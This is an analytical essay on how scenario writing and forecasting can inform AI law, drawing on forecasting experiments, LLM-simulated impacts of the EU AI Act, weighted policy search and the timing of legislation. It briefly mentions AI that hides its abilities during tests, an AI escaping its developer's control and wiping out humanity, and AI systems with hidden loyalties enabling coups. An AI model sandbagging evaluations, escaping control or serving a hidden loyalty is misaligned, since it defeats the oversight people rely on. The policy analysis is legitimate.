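Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some Americans to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the other group did.

The effect can reverse if the outcome is hard to picture. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, rated their chance of catching the disease higher than did students who only read about those symptoms. But students who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, rated their chance lower than did those who only read about them.

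Scenarios could distort a comparison between AI dangers because some dangers are easier to picture than others. Almost anyone can picture a fraudster with a cloned voice, but few can picture how a company would lose control of a model that runs its research. If a committee asks its members to imagine both, they may come to think fraud more likely and loss of control less likely, whatever the real chances are.

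### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Companies pay consultants to run scenario exercises partly because the exercises are supposed to correct overconfidence. According to Econlib (2006), the consultants ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and to write full stories about what could lead to each one. Philip Tetlock tried this with political experts, in exercises about the futures of Canada and Japan. The experts gave probabilities for futures of which only one could happen, such as Quebec staying in Canada or leaving it. After they had worked through stories about the different futures, their probabilities added up to more than 100 percent.

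Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who rely on one big idea "hedgehogs". Foxes were the better forecasters in his main study, but they were more easily misled in these exercises. They are good at seeing how almost anything could happen, so they believed each story a little. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the stories that didn't fit their theory.

Suppose a Senate analyst gives an approval law a 50 percent chance of helping, a 30 percent chance of making little difference and a 20 percent chance of doing harm. After writing a story for each outcome, she raises her figures to 55, 45 and 40 percent, which add up to 140. She can divide each by 1.4 to bring the total back to 100, which gives 39, 32 and 29 percent. Her estimate of the chance of harm has still risen from 20 to 29 percent, although she has learned nothing new about the law.

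### Scenarios that made people less sure

Other experiments support the consultants. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions and how likely each of their answers was to be right. People who had to write down a reason their answer might be wrong became less overconfident, while writing down a reason it was right made little difference. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so this was probably an improvement, though wider ranges aren't always more accurate.

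The best evidence on accuracy comes from the forecasting tournament that produced Tetlock's superforecasters. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training took 45 minutes. Forecasters learned to generate new futures and consider more possibilities in the scenario training, and to look up how often similar events had happened and average several estimates in the probability training.

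The researchers scored the first year's forecasts on 85 questions about world politics. On their scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. For questions that stayed open at least a month, the average scores were:

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
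|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Across all the questions, forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training, and those with probability training did better still. The differences were modest, and by the last week the teams with scenario training were doing slightly worse than the untrained teams. In the second year the researchers kept only the probability training.

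This seems to contradict the Canadian and Japanese exercises, although Tetlock worked on both projects. The results probably differ because the tournament's scenario training warned people not to predict too much change, and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the training a rare exception to the generally weak evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases. The tournament can't show whether the stories or the warnings helped, because everyone who received either received both.

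### An experiment with Article 50 of the EU AI Act

None of these experiments concerned a law, but Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) tested scenarios directly on an AI law in *Simulating Policy Impacts*. They asked GPT-4 to write short stories, set in the United States in 2029, in which generative AI does harm through the media. They then gave it the text of Article 50 of the EU AI Act and asked it to rewrite each story as if that law applied. Article 50 requires companies to be transparent, for example by telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and by marking AI-generated content.

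The researchers used a list of 50 harms in ten groups, taken from an earlier study of stories written by people. They needed the list because GPT-4 repeated the same few ideas when given only the name of a group. Nine in ten of its stories about well-being dealt with mental harm, and none with physical harm. Even with the full list, GPT-4 failed to write usable stories about 11 of the harms, including discrimination. That left 39 harms with three pairs of stories each, or 117 pairs.

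The raters were 234 people living in the United States. Each of them read three pairs and rated both versions of each story from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- Severity was how bad the events in the story were.
- Plausibility was how reasonable it was to conclude that they might happen.
- Magnitude was how many people the harm could affect, from a small number to the majority of society.
- Specificity to vulnerable populations was how far the risk fell on people who already face a greater risk of poor physical and social health.

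Readers' average severity rating fell from 3.66 without the law to 3.28 with it. Magnitude fell from 3.79 to 3.56, and specificity from 3.06 to 2.93. Readers found both futures believable and rated their plausibility almost the same, at 3.94 and 3.91, so a lawmaker can't use these ratings to decide which future to expect.

The law seemed to reduce some harms more than others. Severity ratings fell by 0.63 points for labour, where most stories were about journalists, and by 0.44 for well-being, which covered mental harm and addiction to personalised media. They also fell for political harms, loss of autonomy, copyright, media quality and trust. Ratings did not change significantly for social cohesion, where the stories were about polarisation, for security, where they were about hacking, or for education. Security and education had only six pairs of stories each, too few to rule out a modest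 effect. Readers rated one harm, "media fatigue", as slightly worse under the law, perhaps because a label gives people one more thing to think about.

All these figures measure what readers thought of the stories, not the effects of the law. In one story, an AI news generator invents a scandal that forces a candidate out of a race. In GPT-4's rewritten version, the article has a label and its readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. A legislator needs to know whether real readers would do so, but the story contains only an assumption that they would.

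A scenario could also misstate the law. In another pair of scenarios, a reader called Mary escapes from a partisan bubble because the law requires a label on every AI-written news story. Severity fell by two points, one of the largest improvements Barnett and colleagues describe. But Article 50 exempts text that a human editor has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for, so Mary might never have seen a label.

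The experiment would have been more convincing with a control group of stories that GPT-4 rewrote under an irrelevant law, such as one on dog licences. If severity had fallen in those stories too, some of the improvement would have come from the request for a rewrite and not from Article 50.

The readers also hardly agreed with one another. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) reused the ratings to simulate packages of policies in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They reported an average agreement of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. An average over hundreds of ratings can still be informative, but only about six people rated each pair, so the results for single stories mean little.

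The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, which is now very old. A current model would probably read the law more carefully and cover a wider range of harms. But its predictions of how people respond to labels would still be guesses, and better prose might make them more persuasive without making them more accurate. Once Article 50 has been in force for a few years, researchers could compare the ratings with what happened.

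### What citizens and lawyers foresaw

Lawmakers can also ask the people a law would affect to write the stories. In spring 2025, for *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) asked 100 people to imagine how generative AI might affect a legal dispute five years later. They recruited 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals in the EU, and the same numbers in the United States. The writers had to spend at least 25 minutes on their stories and promise not to use a language model. Even so, 19 people withdrew their stories after the researchers asked them about flags from AI-detection software, and the researchers had to recruit replacements.

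The professionals saw more uses for AI than the citizens did. Six of the 25 professionals in each region described AI managing a law firm's cases, for example by assigning them to staff, and no citizen did. All four groups expected lower costs and faster work, and the risk they mentioned most was that AI would make mistakes.

The groups differed more on the other risks. Citizens, especially in the EU, worried about losing human contact in the legal process. American citizens and European professionals often feared bias and injustice. American professionals rarely mentioned these, and most EU citizens didn't either. EU citizens also saw the fewest benefits, with 14 mentions compared with 23 to 27 in the other groups. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences are suggestive at most.

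Some of the stories raise questions that could help someone drafting a law. The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when judges use it to research or apply the law, but generally not when lawyers or citizens do. In one American professional's story, a paralegal trusts an AI summary that mistranslates parts of an asylum seeker's statement and understates what happened to her, and she is denied asylum. The harm starts in a lawyer's office, before any judge sees the case. The story gives a legislator reason to ask whether the Act should distinguish between judges' and lawyers' use in this way, though one invented case doesn't show that such mistakes are common.

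The study is good evidence that different people foresee different things. It is weaker evidence that writing stories helps people foresee risks, because Kieslich and colleagues didn't ask a comparison group simply to list them. That group might have raised the same worries in much less time.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

A published forecast can also help bring about or prevent the outcome it describes, an effect called reflexivity. Moore's Law began as the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies then built that rate into their plans and invested to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to do the same. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's view that it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

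An AI scenario could work in the same way. A story in which China is two months behind might persuade American officials to reject a slowdown and Chinese officials to spend more, which would intensify the race. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) warns that forecasts can make an outcome more likely by influencing decision-makers, markets or public opinion. Forecasts about laws can also have side effects. If developers expect Congress to require approval from January 2028, they may rush out models in late 2027 that they would otherwise have tested for longer.

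Other forecasts help prevent what they describe. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by late January if nothing changed. It also estimated that the epidemic would almost be over by then if about 70 percent of patients were in settings where they were unlikely to infect others. Governments sent far more help, people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases.

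Forecasters can allow for such reactions in principle. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 40 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and for every 10 points in a published forecast, the government takes steps that lower the chance by 5 points. A forecast of 40 percent would lower the real chance to 20 percent, and a forecast of 20 percent would lower it to 30 percent, so both would be wrong. A forecast of 27 percent would be right, because it would lower the real chance to about 27 percent. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that at least one forecast stays correct after people react to it, provided their reactions change smoothly with the published figure.

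An exaggerated forecast would prevent more harm than the accurate one, though. Publishing 60 percent would lower the real chance to 10 percent if people believed it. Anyone who writes a dystopian scenario to prevent it therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and readers have a reason to discount it. As the disease centre did with Ebola, the writer can avoid this conflict by publishing a conditional forecast, such as a 40 percent chance if the government does nothing. The government can then act on the forecast without making it wrong.

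### Whether an averted dystopia can be shown to have been right

A conditional forecast is still hard to check once the government has acted. The Ebola estimate may have been right, or the epidemic may have been about to slow down anyway. The American military built 11 treatment centres in Liberia, and nine never treated an Ebola patient because cases had fallen by the time they opened. Supporters of the forecast can reply that the warning also led to faster measures, such as safer burials.

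If Congress passes a law to prevent an AI disaster and no disaster follows, that doesn't show that the law worked or that it was unnecessary. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a dystopian scenario describes a real danger. If the danger is real, the chance of disaster is 40 percent without the law and 10 percent with it. If it isn't, there will be no disaster either way. After the law passes and no disaster happens, she should put the chance that the danger was real at (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1), or about 47 percent, which is only slightly lower than before.

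Evidence about the steps leading to the disaster can be much more informative. Suppose the scenario also includes inspectors finding a model that hides its abilities during tests, which is 70 percent likely if the danger is real and 5 percent likely if it isn't. If they do find one, the chance that the danger was real rises from 47 to about 93 percent, even though the disaster never happened. But the writer has to name such signs in advance, which Lasswell did not do for the garrison state.

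Comparisons with places that didn't act can also help. Before 2000, many governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that might misread the new date. Some countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. This suggests the danger was smaller than many people feared, although those countries also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. But for a danger like losing control of a very capable AI system, there might be no unaffected country to use as a comparison.

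If a dystopia was averted, we can therefore show that it was probable, but not that it was certain. A legislature that requires stronger proof before it credits a warning will credit only warnings that failed to prevent the outcome they described.

### Safeguards that have worked in tests

Some of these errors are easy to reduce. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked instead how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 percent made the error. A committee could likewise ask a witness to consider 100 futures with the law, and to say in how many a serious AI accident happens by 2032 and in how many it happens the way the story describes. Most people will notice that the second number can't be larger than the first.

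Writing a story with a different ending also helps. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who had explained why one outcome might happen became less convinced of it after explaining another plausible outcome, even if it wasn't the exact opposite. A bill's sponsor could write a story like Neil Chilson's, in which the law does harm, before estimating its benefits, and Chilson could write one in which the law does good before estimating its harms.

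The analyst assigns probabilities after the stories are written, and the tournament's training is a good model for this step. She looks up how often similar laws have worked, averages several people's estimates, and checks that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100 percent. These steps take less than an hour to teach. If a language model writes the stories, she should give it a list of harms drawn up by people, since GPT-4 overlooked many such harms without a list.

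Working in teams also improved accuracy. In the tournament's first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly placed some forecasters in groups of up to 25 who could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. Forecasters in these groups were more accurate than those who worked alone but could see others' predictions, who in turn were more accurate than those who worked entirely by themselves.

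However, the tournament's questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, so these gains may not carry over to forecasts of a law's effects years later.

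## Who sets the goals and decides which futures count as good

Suppose a committee had a perfect forecast for one approval law. By 2032 the law would prevent 200 deaths from AI-assisted attacks, cost consumers $2 billion in delayed products, and leave three frontier developers in business instead of eight. A senator who looks only at lives and money still has to decide whether preventing a death is worth more than $10 million. American transport officials value it at about $13 million when they assess safety rules, and by that measure the law is just worth passing. A colleague who fears powerful companies may vote against it because it would leave five fewer developers, but would have to judge how many lives a competitive market is worth without help from the forecast.

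The analyst had to decide how much harm equals how much cost before filling in the fictional loss table for three AI laws, and the table doesn't show that decision.

### A search with three weights

In 2026, Barnett and colleagues designed a method in which analysts must state such trade-offs before they look for a policy. It reuses stories from the Article 50 experiment about three harms that generative AI could do through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, such as better teaching of digital literacy in schools. They suggested 31 for political manipulation alone, which can be combined into more than two billion different policy packages.

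Each package gets a score:

F = αM − βC + γD

In words, the score is perceived harm reduction (M) minus cost (C) plus public support (D), after multiplying each by a weight that the analyst chooses. The researchers measured the three parts like this:

- For M, a language model rewrote three stories as if the package were in force, then rated the old and new versions. The fall in severity counted for 65 percent and the fall in the number of people affected for 35 percent.
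- For C, the researchers themselves rated each measure from 1 (affordable within existing budgets) to 3 (needing substantial new money or major changes) and added up the ratings. They could also call a measure unworkable, and one such vote was enough to exclude it whenever cost counted.
- For D, members of the public rated how much they agreed with each measure, from 1 to 7, and its priority, from 1 to 3. The researchers multiplied the two averages for each measure, then took the mean across the package.

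There were too many possible packages to rate them all, so the team used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution. For political manipulation, it began with about 200 random packages. Packages with high scores were more likely to become parents, which swapped some of their measures to produce new packages. Occasionally the algorithm also added or removed a measure at random. The search stopped when the scores no longer improved. This method finds good packages, but not always the best one.

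The table gives averages across the three harms. The last two columns show how far the model's ratings fell, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What counted | Measures chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Mostly harm reduction | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Harm reduction and cost | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
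| Harm reduction and support | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Mostly support | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Mostly cost | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

With equal weights, the search never returned more than two measures. For political manipulation it returned only one, that technology companies should be open about how they collect and use data. When only harm reduction counted, packages had between 7 and 15 measures. One package against sensationalism had 12, and the experts had judged four of them unworkable, including a law against using AI to misrepresent the facts. The extra measures also achieved little. When harm and cost counted equally, packages had about three measures and reduced severity 95 percent as much as eleven measures did.

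### Choices hidden in the formula

Even with equal weights, the results depend on how the formula combines scores. It adds up the costs of all the measures in a package but averages their public support. The public gave a score of 19.74 to news publishers being open about their use of AI, and 18.04 to schools teaching digital literacy. A package with both scores 18.89 for support, less than the first measure alone, even though people like both. Barnett and colleagues chose an average so that the search wouldn't pick every measure. That was reasonable, but it helps explain why equal weights led to such short packages.

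How the problem is defined also affects which measures are chosen. When the researchers looked for one package of measures against all three harms, weighted equally, 73 percent of the chosen measures came from the list for political manipulation and only two came from the list for unemployment. A journalist who has lost her job would do better if the legislature treated unemployment as a separate problem.

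Even calling a policy "unworkable" can involve a value judgement. The experts rejected government punishment of fake news on principle, because it would violate freedom of speech. They rejected labels on all AI-generated social media posts because nobody can reliably identify such posts. Yet since September 2025 China has required platforms to look for AI-generated content and label it, including content they only suspect is AI-generated. Platforms will miss some posts and mislabel others, but a legislature might accept those errors.

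To check whether a language model could stand in for human readers, the team had 109 US residents each rate six of 18 stories. Ratings from the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, correlated with the human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The human ratings didn't differ significantly between demographic groups. This is fairly good evidence that the model can predict an average reader's reaction to stories like these. But the formula depends on how much a reader's rating changes when a law is added to the story, which the study tested only indirectly.

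As in the Article 50 experiment, the ratings measure perceived harm, so a package that only reassured readers would score as well as one that protected them. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and say real use would need a proper expert panel and a representative sample of the public. No policymaker has tried it yet. One run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days, so a legislature could afford many runs, but it would still have to choose the weights.

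### Human dignity and the Cold War

The founders of the New Haven School named human dignity as their goal, but their critics say this was broad enough to justify whatever the United States wanted to do. McDougal, one of the founders, defended the legality of American thermonuclear tests in the Marshall Islands in the 1950s. In 1984 he represented the United States at the International Court of Justice after Nicaragua sued over American support for the Contra rebels. Samuel Moyn, a historian of law, writes in his foreword to *The New Haven School* that McDougal's accounts of how law served human dignity "supported American war-making without exception".

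Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British judge on the same court, objected more generally in 1971 that a goal as broad as human dignity would let officials interpret a treaty however they liked and would "open the door to anarchy and abuse".

Other readers suspected the opposite bias. In 1964 the lawyer Alwyn Freeman asked whether Lasswell's hope that people would identify with a community larger than the nation was closer to socialism than to Western thought. Falk (1965), in *International Legal Order*, found it ironic that two such firm defenders of the West would be accused of socialism. But Falk also thought McDougal had never properly reconciled his support for Western uses of force with his call for restraints that bind every state. A goal that readers can associate with either socialism or American empire doesn't rule out much.

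Burns Weston, another of McDougal's followers, replied that Falk's concern for impartiality was "a bit excessive". Rosalyn Higgins sided with McDougal over Falk, but with reservations. She saw a very fine line between pursuing the goals of a liberal democratic community and approving anything a liberal democracy does to a totalitarian state, and she thought McDougal's defence of the nuclear tests crossed it. When she asked him in 1993 how his approach differed from letting the ends justify the means, he answered that "we don't approve of all means". She then suggested that some texts, such as a statute that fixes the number of judges on a court, leave no room for interpretation, but he wouldn't accept even that limit.

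Present-day members and admirers defend the approach on broader grounds. Wiessner says it applies across cultures, and Hathaway stresses that its founders, unlike the political realists of their time, thought legal authority mattered as well as power. But neither point provides the weights missing from the five tasks.

The best defence of the method is that using it doesn't require supporting American foreign policy. Falk used it to argue for tighter legal limits on the United States. Moyn also grants that strict attention to legal texts may restrain powerful states no better than this method does. This clears the method of a built-in American bias, but it also means that the disputed cases were decided by the people applying the standard of human dignity rather than by the standard itself.

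Vague goals also tend to favour whoever will interpret them. Derrig reports in *The New Haven School* that in treaty negotiations today, powerful states usually want broad wording, while weaker ones want precise clauses they can rely on. An AI bill that promises to protect "security and human flourishing" would probably similarly favour the agency and the companies with the best lawyers.

### Four dystopias and their laws

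Dystopian scenarios express goals less openly, through the writer's choice of what to fear. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control and eventually wipes out humanity. They want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would make it illegal to keep more than a handful of the best AI chips, perhaps eight of the top chips from 2024, without international monitoring.

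In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned of a different disaster, in which China steals American research or catches up and gains a decisive military advantage. He called for far tighter security at American laboratories and argued that the US government would have to take charge of building superintelligence.

That remedy is close to what Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar fear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. A president or chief executive with AI systems loyal only to him might not need them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want tests for hidden loyalties and a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They advise against a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

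The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, worries most about regulation. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he predicted that big AI companies would use public fear to form a government-protected cartel. He wanted start-ups and freely downloadable models to face no new barriers, and pointed out that most of the bad things people could do with AI are already illegal. Like Aschenbrenner, he feared a Chinese victory, but he drew a different conclusion, that America's private companies should race ahead as fast as they can.

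A law that requires approval only before public release would disappoint all four camps. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that Sable could escape before anyone applied for approval. Aschenbrenner would say the law does nothing about theft. Davidson and his colleagues could complain that it keeps the public waiting while insiders use the best model, and Andreessen could complain that only large companies can afford to comply. A legislator who has heard only one of these stories may think the bill has only one flaw, and fixing that flaw could make another worse. For example, an international authority strong enough to control the world's AI chips would also be a prize for anyone trying to seize power.

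Arvidsson and Tranter (2026), in *Ordering of Human-Artificial Intelligent Constructs*, reduce the legal debate about AI to two pictures of the future. In one, AI brings abundance, and the law relies on intellectual property, contracts and companies. In the other, AI threatens harm and human obsolescence, and a regulatory state is needed, with risk assessments and perhaps licences. They argue that both pictures continue a roughly 150-year-old quarrel over capitalism, and that predictions about AI draw more on old stories of artificial life than on hard evidence.

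Their division fits Andreessen and the EU AI Act well, but not Davidson and his colleagues, who fear the state as well as companies. The charge about evidence is also too sweeping, as the grading of *AI 2027* showed. But someone who agreed with every figure in that story could still disagree with it about how much economic growth to give up for safety.

### Science fiction and legal thinking

Many people first saw these dystopias in films. In *The Rule of Law, Science Fiction and Fears of Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2022) argues that such films may change what people expect from the rule of law, the principle that governments should not use power arbitrarily. He begins with three thinkers whose accounts of the principle grew out of fear: John Locke, of arbitrary royal and papal power; A. V. Dicey, of officials who made decisions outside the courts; and Friedrich Hayek, of totalitarian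 control.

Burgess thinks fear of AI could have a similar influence once governments use it to exercise power. He imagines an AI that can add drugs to a list of banned substances, with humans only supervising, and later a legislature made up entirely of AI systems. Citizens might then demand protection from lawmakers who aren't bound by their own laws. Popular films would have prepared them to fear AI, which by his count endangers people in four of the top five on *Empire* magazine's list of the best science fiction films.

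The argument is plausible, but Burgess doesn't measure whether the films changed anyone's opinion. Rankings show what people enjoy, and the same audiences also love R2-D2, a friendly robot. The three thinkers' fears weren't irrational, so a law prompted by fear isn't necessarily bad.

The history of the American anti-hacking law offers more direct evidence. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a military computer, which nearly starts a nuclear war. A House subcommittee showed a clip at a hearing that year. A 1984 House report called the film a realistic picture of what a home computer could dial into, and Congress passed an anti-hacking statute that year, which it expanded in 1986 into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Real teenagers were also breaking into computers in 1983, so Congress might have acted without the film. The 1984 statute covered break-ins like the teenager's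 but did not address whether a computer should control nuclear missiles.

### Sharing the choice

To avoid basing the law on a single dystopia, a committee could ask each group to describe the disaster it fears and one that its own preferred law might cause. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to describe a corrupt monitoring authority, and Andreessen would have to describe a freely downloaded model that helps someone start an epidemic. But the committee would still choose whom to invite, and well-funded groups can afford better writers. Foreigners and future generations, whom an American law could also affect, would probably have no one to write for them.

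Publishing the weights lets other people rerun the analysis with different ones. It can also show where people don't need to agree on goals. In the search by Barnett and colleagues, which covered many different weights, 69 percent of the final packages against political manipulation included openness about data collection. But published weights don't reveal every value choice. The researchers put harm, cost and support on a common scale by comparing each package with 1,000 random ones. Adding a dozen very expensive measures to the list would make the random packages vary more in cost, so each extra point of cost would count for less under the same weights.

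Analysts could instead show legislators every package that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and let them choose from those. Barnett and colleagues preferred to fix the weights first, so that users have to state their priorities openly. That makes it harder to invent a principle to justify a package someone already likes. But few people know what a weight of 0.5 on cost means until they see which packages it favors. A committee could publish its first weights, look at the results, and explain any change.

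The public can also help set the goals. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry brought 447 citizens together online to discuss scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. In July the legislature passed a law that put new duties on advertising platforms. This example is encouraging, but almost everyone opposes scams, and the method is harder to use when people want different things.

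Barnett and colleagues suggest that experts first remove unworkable measures, the algorithm then searches for ways to reduce harm, experts estimate the costs, and finally the public votes. The public can therefore choose only from the measures left after the earlier steps. In the study itself, members of the public also proposed the measures, which gave them more influence.

Averages can also hide a minority's low support for a measure. If four-fifths of the public give a measure 20 points for support and the rest give it 2, it averages 16.4 and ranks above a measure that everybody rates at 16. Barnett and colleagues recommend rules to protect minorities, and suggest that later versions could try to minimise the harm to the worst-off group, though someone would then have to decide which groups to compare.

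Sometimes the public has no single ranking of goals. Suppose a third of citizens put safety first, then growth, then privacy. Another third put growth first, then privacy, then safety, and the rest put privacy first, then safety, then growth. Two-thirds of citizens rank safety above growth, two-thirds growth above privacy, and two-thirds privacy above safety. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Better surveys can't remove it, so someone has to choose which majority to overrule. An elected legislature has a better claim to do so than a panel of experts, because voters can replace it.

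## Whether to legislate early or wait

A legislature that has settled its goals still has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why early and late action both tend to go wrong. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about the harm it will do, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes this passage but argues that this isn't a true dilemma.

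A technology becomes harder to control partly because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later legal study, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct limits on it. For example, a hospital that has reorganised its wards around an AI system will probably lobby against a rule that takes the system away.

### A calculation with invented numbers

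Suppose a law passed now costs 10 if it proves unnecessary, and there is an 80 percent chance that it will. Acting now then costs 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If Congress waits, it learns whether the danger is real and passes the law only if it is. But in the 20 percent of cases where the danger is real, a harm of 100 may come before Congress can pass anything. If the probability of that is q, waiting costs 0.2 × q × 100 = 20q, so waiting is better only if q is below 0.4. (The cost of complying with a necessary law drops out, because Congress would pass that law sooner or later.)

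All these numbers are fictional, and the answer changes a good deal with each of them:

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 |
| The danger has a 50% chance of being real | 0.1 |
| The harm is 1,000 | 0.04 |
| An unnecessary law costs 20 | 0.8 |
| The early law prevents only half the harm | 0.9 |

Dickinson would dispute the cost of 10 for an unnecessary law. He thinks early statutes lock in a technology's first designs and push innovation into fields with fewer rules. In his view, lawmakers also end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". If an unnecessary law costs more than 25, waiting is better even if the harm is certain to come before a later law.

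The AI Futures Project would raise the chance that the danger is real, the size of the harm, and q, because AI in its scenarios improves too fast for a legislature to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor would lower q, since they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, and would reduce the harm by strengthening defences. Scenario planners would rather not rely on the 20 percent at all, and would look for measures with few drawbacks if they prove unnecessary. A follower of the New Haven School would ask whose losses the 10 and the 100 include.

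The last row of the table comes closest to Collingridge's worry. It assumes that lawmakers who act early aim at the wrong thing and prevent only half the harm, while a law written later, with better knowledge, would prevent all the harm that hasn't already happened. Lawmakers who don't yet know what to aim at can therefore be right to wait, even if the danger is serious.

The value of q also depends on how long a legislature takes. Suppose a real danger has a 20 percent chance of causing the harm each year. If Congress needs two years to recognise the danger and get a law working, q is 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent, and waiting is slightly better. If it needs three years, q is 49 percent, and acting now is better.

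### The EU AI Act as a test

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or keeping a lift safe, which fits badly with a model that has many uses. Some officials had noticed this gap and started drafting rules for general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the duties for such models in the final Act took shape after the release. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with its provisions due to apply at different times.

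The EU has since postponed some of those parts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, leaves the Act with these dates:

| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
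| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay was needed because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, many countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs too much. These reasons have little to do with AI itself. Lawmakers had misjudged how fast standards bodies and national governments would work. A scenario about the Act's effects could have included late standards as easily as a new kind of model.

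The European Commission proposed these changes in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) without a full impact assessment, writing that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept, because there were three options to compare. The first was to keep the original dates. The second, which the Commission proposed, was to start the high-risk duties a set time after it confirmed that standards or other help were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The third was to set new fixed dates, as the enacted regulation does. A start that depends on standards gives companies time to use them, but it also gives anyone who dislikes the duties a reason to slow the standards down.

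The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on June 16, 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and it entered into force on July 27, according to *AI Act Documents*. It delayed the main high-risk duties six days before they would have begun, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary and were worse off than those that had bet on a delay. If legislators often postpone duties this late, companies will learn to wait before preparing.

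The Act supports both halves of the dilemma to some extent. Its drafters failed to foresee the most important AI product of the next two years, but they could still add general-purpose models because the bill hadn't passed. However, the finished Act could still be changed. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law. It delayed duties and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, citing developments since 2024 as the reason for the ban.

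The time it takes to pass and apply a law is also a reason to start early. The EU's rules for hiring software will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to application. If the EU had waited for ChatGPT before proposing them and then taken as long, they would start to apply in the summer of 2029. A legislature can move much faster, though. California's SB 53, the safety transparency law, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires less than the EU Act, and its drafters could build on the long argument over SB 1047.

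### Computing thresholds as forecasts

Both laws use the amount of computation in training, measured in operations (individual additions or multiplications), to decide which models need extra attention. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the resulting duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

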